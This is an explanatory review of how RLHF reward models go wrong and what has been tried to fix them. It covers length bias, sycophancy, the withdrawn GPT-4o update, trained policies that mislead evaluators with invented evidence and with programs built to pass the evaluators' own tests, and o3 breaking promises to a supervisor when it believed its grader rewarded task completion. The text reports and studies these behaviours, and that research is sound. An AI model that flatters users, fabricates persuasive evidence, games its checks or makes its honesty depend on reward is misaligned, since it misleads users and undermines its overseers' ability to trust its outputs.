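Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied how RLHF lengthens answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on Stack Exchange, and pairs in which a language model wrote one response to be better and the other to be worse (RLCD).

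| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward model score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared the scores before and after RLHF within each group. For WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained, because the policy had raised its score by writing answers more than twice as long.

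They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$r = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here *L* is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The resulting policies beat the supervised fine-tuned model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the real reward models. AI judges made these comparisons, and their own bias toward long answers may have inflated both sets of figures.

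But extra length alone was not enough to make answers win. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight WebGPT answers, their selections averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, leading the policy to add descriptive detail instead. Some of the added length was probably useful to readers.

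WebGPT's labelers chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. The model gave both answers in most pairs nearly the same score. It was confident mainly when labelers had preferred the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes came from favoring the longer answer when labelers had preferred the shorter one. More data can reduce this exaggerated preference for length, as it did for WorldPM's reward models when they were trained on millions of forum votes, but it can't remove the preference that labelers actually have.

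The researchers tried several remedies, including discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. They also tried adding mixed pairs, in which an answer to the right question beats an answer to a different question, even if labelers had rejected the first answer in its original pair. The table shows the results, with win rates measured against the policy from ordinary RLHF. Dashes mark cases with no result.

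| Dataset | Remedy | Reward model accuracy | Correlation with length | Average answer, in tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | None | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| WebGPT | Balanced lengths | 52.6% | −0.13 | – | – |
| WebGPT | Mixed pairs | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack Exchange | None | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| Stack Exchange | Balanced lengths | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
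| Stack Exchange | Mixed pairs | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD | None | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 | – |
| RLCD | Balanced lengths | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Mixed pairs | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

Balancing worked very well for Stack Exchange, where the policy wrote much shorter answers that the judges liked better. For WebGPT, the reward model was barely better than guessing after balancing, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. No remedy worked on all three datasets. A stronger KL penalty and direct length penalties also shortened some answers, but they usually lowered the win rate or stopped the policy from learning.

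AlpacaEval and Arena later corrected their test scores for length and formatting. This removes a developer's reason to favor long answers, but it doesn't change a reward model that has already learned to favor them. Using a larger reward model can help, as it did in NVIDIA's experiments for *Nemotron-Cascade*.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the expense of truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the model was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, the drop for Llama 2.

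To see whether preference data rewards this behavior, they took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula to the labelers' choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1+\dots+\alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal, and each α measures how much that feature affects the choice. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Still, no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

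In a harder test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the researchers compared truthful replies with a sycophantic one. They had used a reward model to pick the sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually convincing. Claude 2's reward model scored it higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The reward model usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Labelers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These labelers were judging someone else's mistake, and people who held the misconception themselves might have preferred the sycophantic reply more often.

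Training Claude 2 against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms became more common during reinforcement learning, including more favorable feedback on work that the user liked. But sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

Newer analyses also attribute less of models' sycophancy to preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's data and Community Alignment, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares the data used at different stages of training and finds that preference data is not consistently more sycophantic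 than supervised fine-tuning data.

A slight tilt in the data can still matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out by how much. Let *p* be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree with a user's false belief. Under the best policy, the share becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_{\text{agree}}}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

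where *m*<sub>agree</sub> is the average of e<sup>r/β</sup> over the responses that agree and *m*<sub>correct</sub> is the same average over those that correct the user.

Suppose 55% of labelers prefer a response that agrees with a false belief over a correct one, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. With β = 0.1, *m*<sub>agree</sub> is 7.4 times *m*<sub>correct</sub>. If the starting policy agreed with the false belief 20% of the time, the best policy does so 65% of the time. If the starting policy agreed only 1% of the time, the best policy does so 7% of the time, so a low starting rate partly limits the harm.

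Sycophancy can increase even when corrections score higher on average, because e<sup>r/β</sup> gives so much weight to the highest scores. For example, suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 10%, which are beautifully written, score 0.3. Sycophancy then falls with β = 1 but rises with β = 0.1.

Both groups also proposed remedies. Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it, which reduced sycophancy somewhat. A better reward model could reduce it much further. When a model told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses about the hardest misconceptions, the one that Claude 2's ordinary reward model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward model that always ranked truthful responses highest. Shapira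 and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep sycophancy from rising during RLHF. To use it, a developer has to know which of the user's beliefs are false, and it doesn't remove any sycophancy that the starting model already has.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

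Thumbs ratings from users are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from the rest.

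A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, and someone who enjoys an answer today may regret following it next month. GPT‑4o's sycophancy didn't come from labelers guessing what someone else wanted, because the users who rated the answers had written the prompts themselves. There were also plenty of people to ask, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

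OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' verdict and later said this was "the wrong call". It restored the earlier version, began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when user trials look good.

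### Wrong answers that persuade

Labelers can also approve a bad answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

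The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering policy, one with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and one with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three policies.

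| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and put at least as much effort into judging the trained policies' answers as the original model's. When answering questions, the trained policies invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but only the latter failed the evaluator's first test.

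It is doubtful how much of this would happen in ordinary RLHF. The critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, reports that the reward models for the question task were not given the passage, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. The policy's copy of the passage was also cut so short during training that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The policy could therefore learn to argue persuasively with little chance of learning to answer correctly.

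The critics repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer Llama model, the full passage and some smaller changes. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming policy, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since human judges often don't see everything either.

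The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, at least for questions that the reward model can check. It doesn't change the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these policies. The flawed setup may even resemble tasks that are too hard or too long for labelers to check, where labelers can also reward only what sounds right. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness, and people approved those policies' wrong answers far less often.

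### Siding with the grader

In all these cases, a policy could learn to flatter or persuade without modeling who is judging it. Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to work out what its grader will reward and do that, regardless of what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to help users whenever the grader rewards answers that serve them.

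Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models false beliefs that put the grader and the user in conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos claiming that graders reward one way of writing a loop in code while users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes loops the way its supposed grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader. The researchers tested several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and found that later versions sided with the grader more.

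They then applied the method to honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks earns a reward, but only indirect evidence about human preference data. The grader in the invented documents was an automatic program for scoring code, and the training run was meant to improve o3's capabilities. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), limits its claims to the kinds of coding task it tested. It raises, but doesn't test, the possibility that a chat model trained with RLHF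 would be most aware of rewards in conversations.

If chat models did learn to seek labelers' approval in this way, better labels would only partly help, because a model could behave well on everything labelers check and still mislead users about the rest.

### Helping labelers and correcting reward models

Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy, but they can also cause systematic errors. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize accuracy, and the resulting models mostly copied text from their input. InstructGPT's labelers were told to reward humility, which may have taught the model to hedge. Labelers also don't always follow instructions, as Anthropic found when its labelers favored responses with broken web addresses.

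Ziegler and colleagues recommend changing what labelers are asked. Instead of choosing between two flawed summaries, a labeler could describe what is wrong with one or correct it. People who disagree about which flaw is worse may still agree that both exist, so their answers are easier to check. This would help when labelers notice faults but misjudge how much they matter, but it wouldn't reveal an invented statistic that nobody looked up.

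Tools such as search engines can help labelers spot errors, as they did in Skywork's labeling experiment. Researchers have also tried having AI models criticize an answer, write tests for a program, split a task into easier parts or debate each other in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few of these researchers had tested whether such help works against subtle, misleading errors, which labelers most need help with. An AI critic can also be persuasive when it is wrong.

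Helping only some labelers can make a large difference. Suppose again that 60% prefer the worse answer, and that an AI critic changes the minds of one in five of them, leaving 48% who prefer it. With β = 0.1 and answers that start out equally likely, the best policy then gives the better answer about twice as often as the worse one, instead of almost never. A critic that raised false alarms about good answers could cause a similarly large shift toward the worse answer.

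Debiasing a reward model corrects a particular fault, such as a preference for long answers or for agreement with the user, without changing the labels. It works only on faults that someone has already identified and can measure. It can also overcorrect, since a longer answer is sometimes more informative and agreement is appropriate when the user is right.

Developers can also reward good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behavior, including areas outside the training scenarios, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. These results don't by themselves show how often a 2026 model still tells users what they want to hear.
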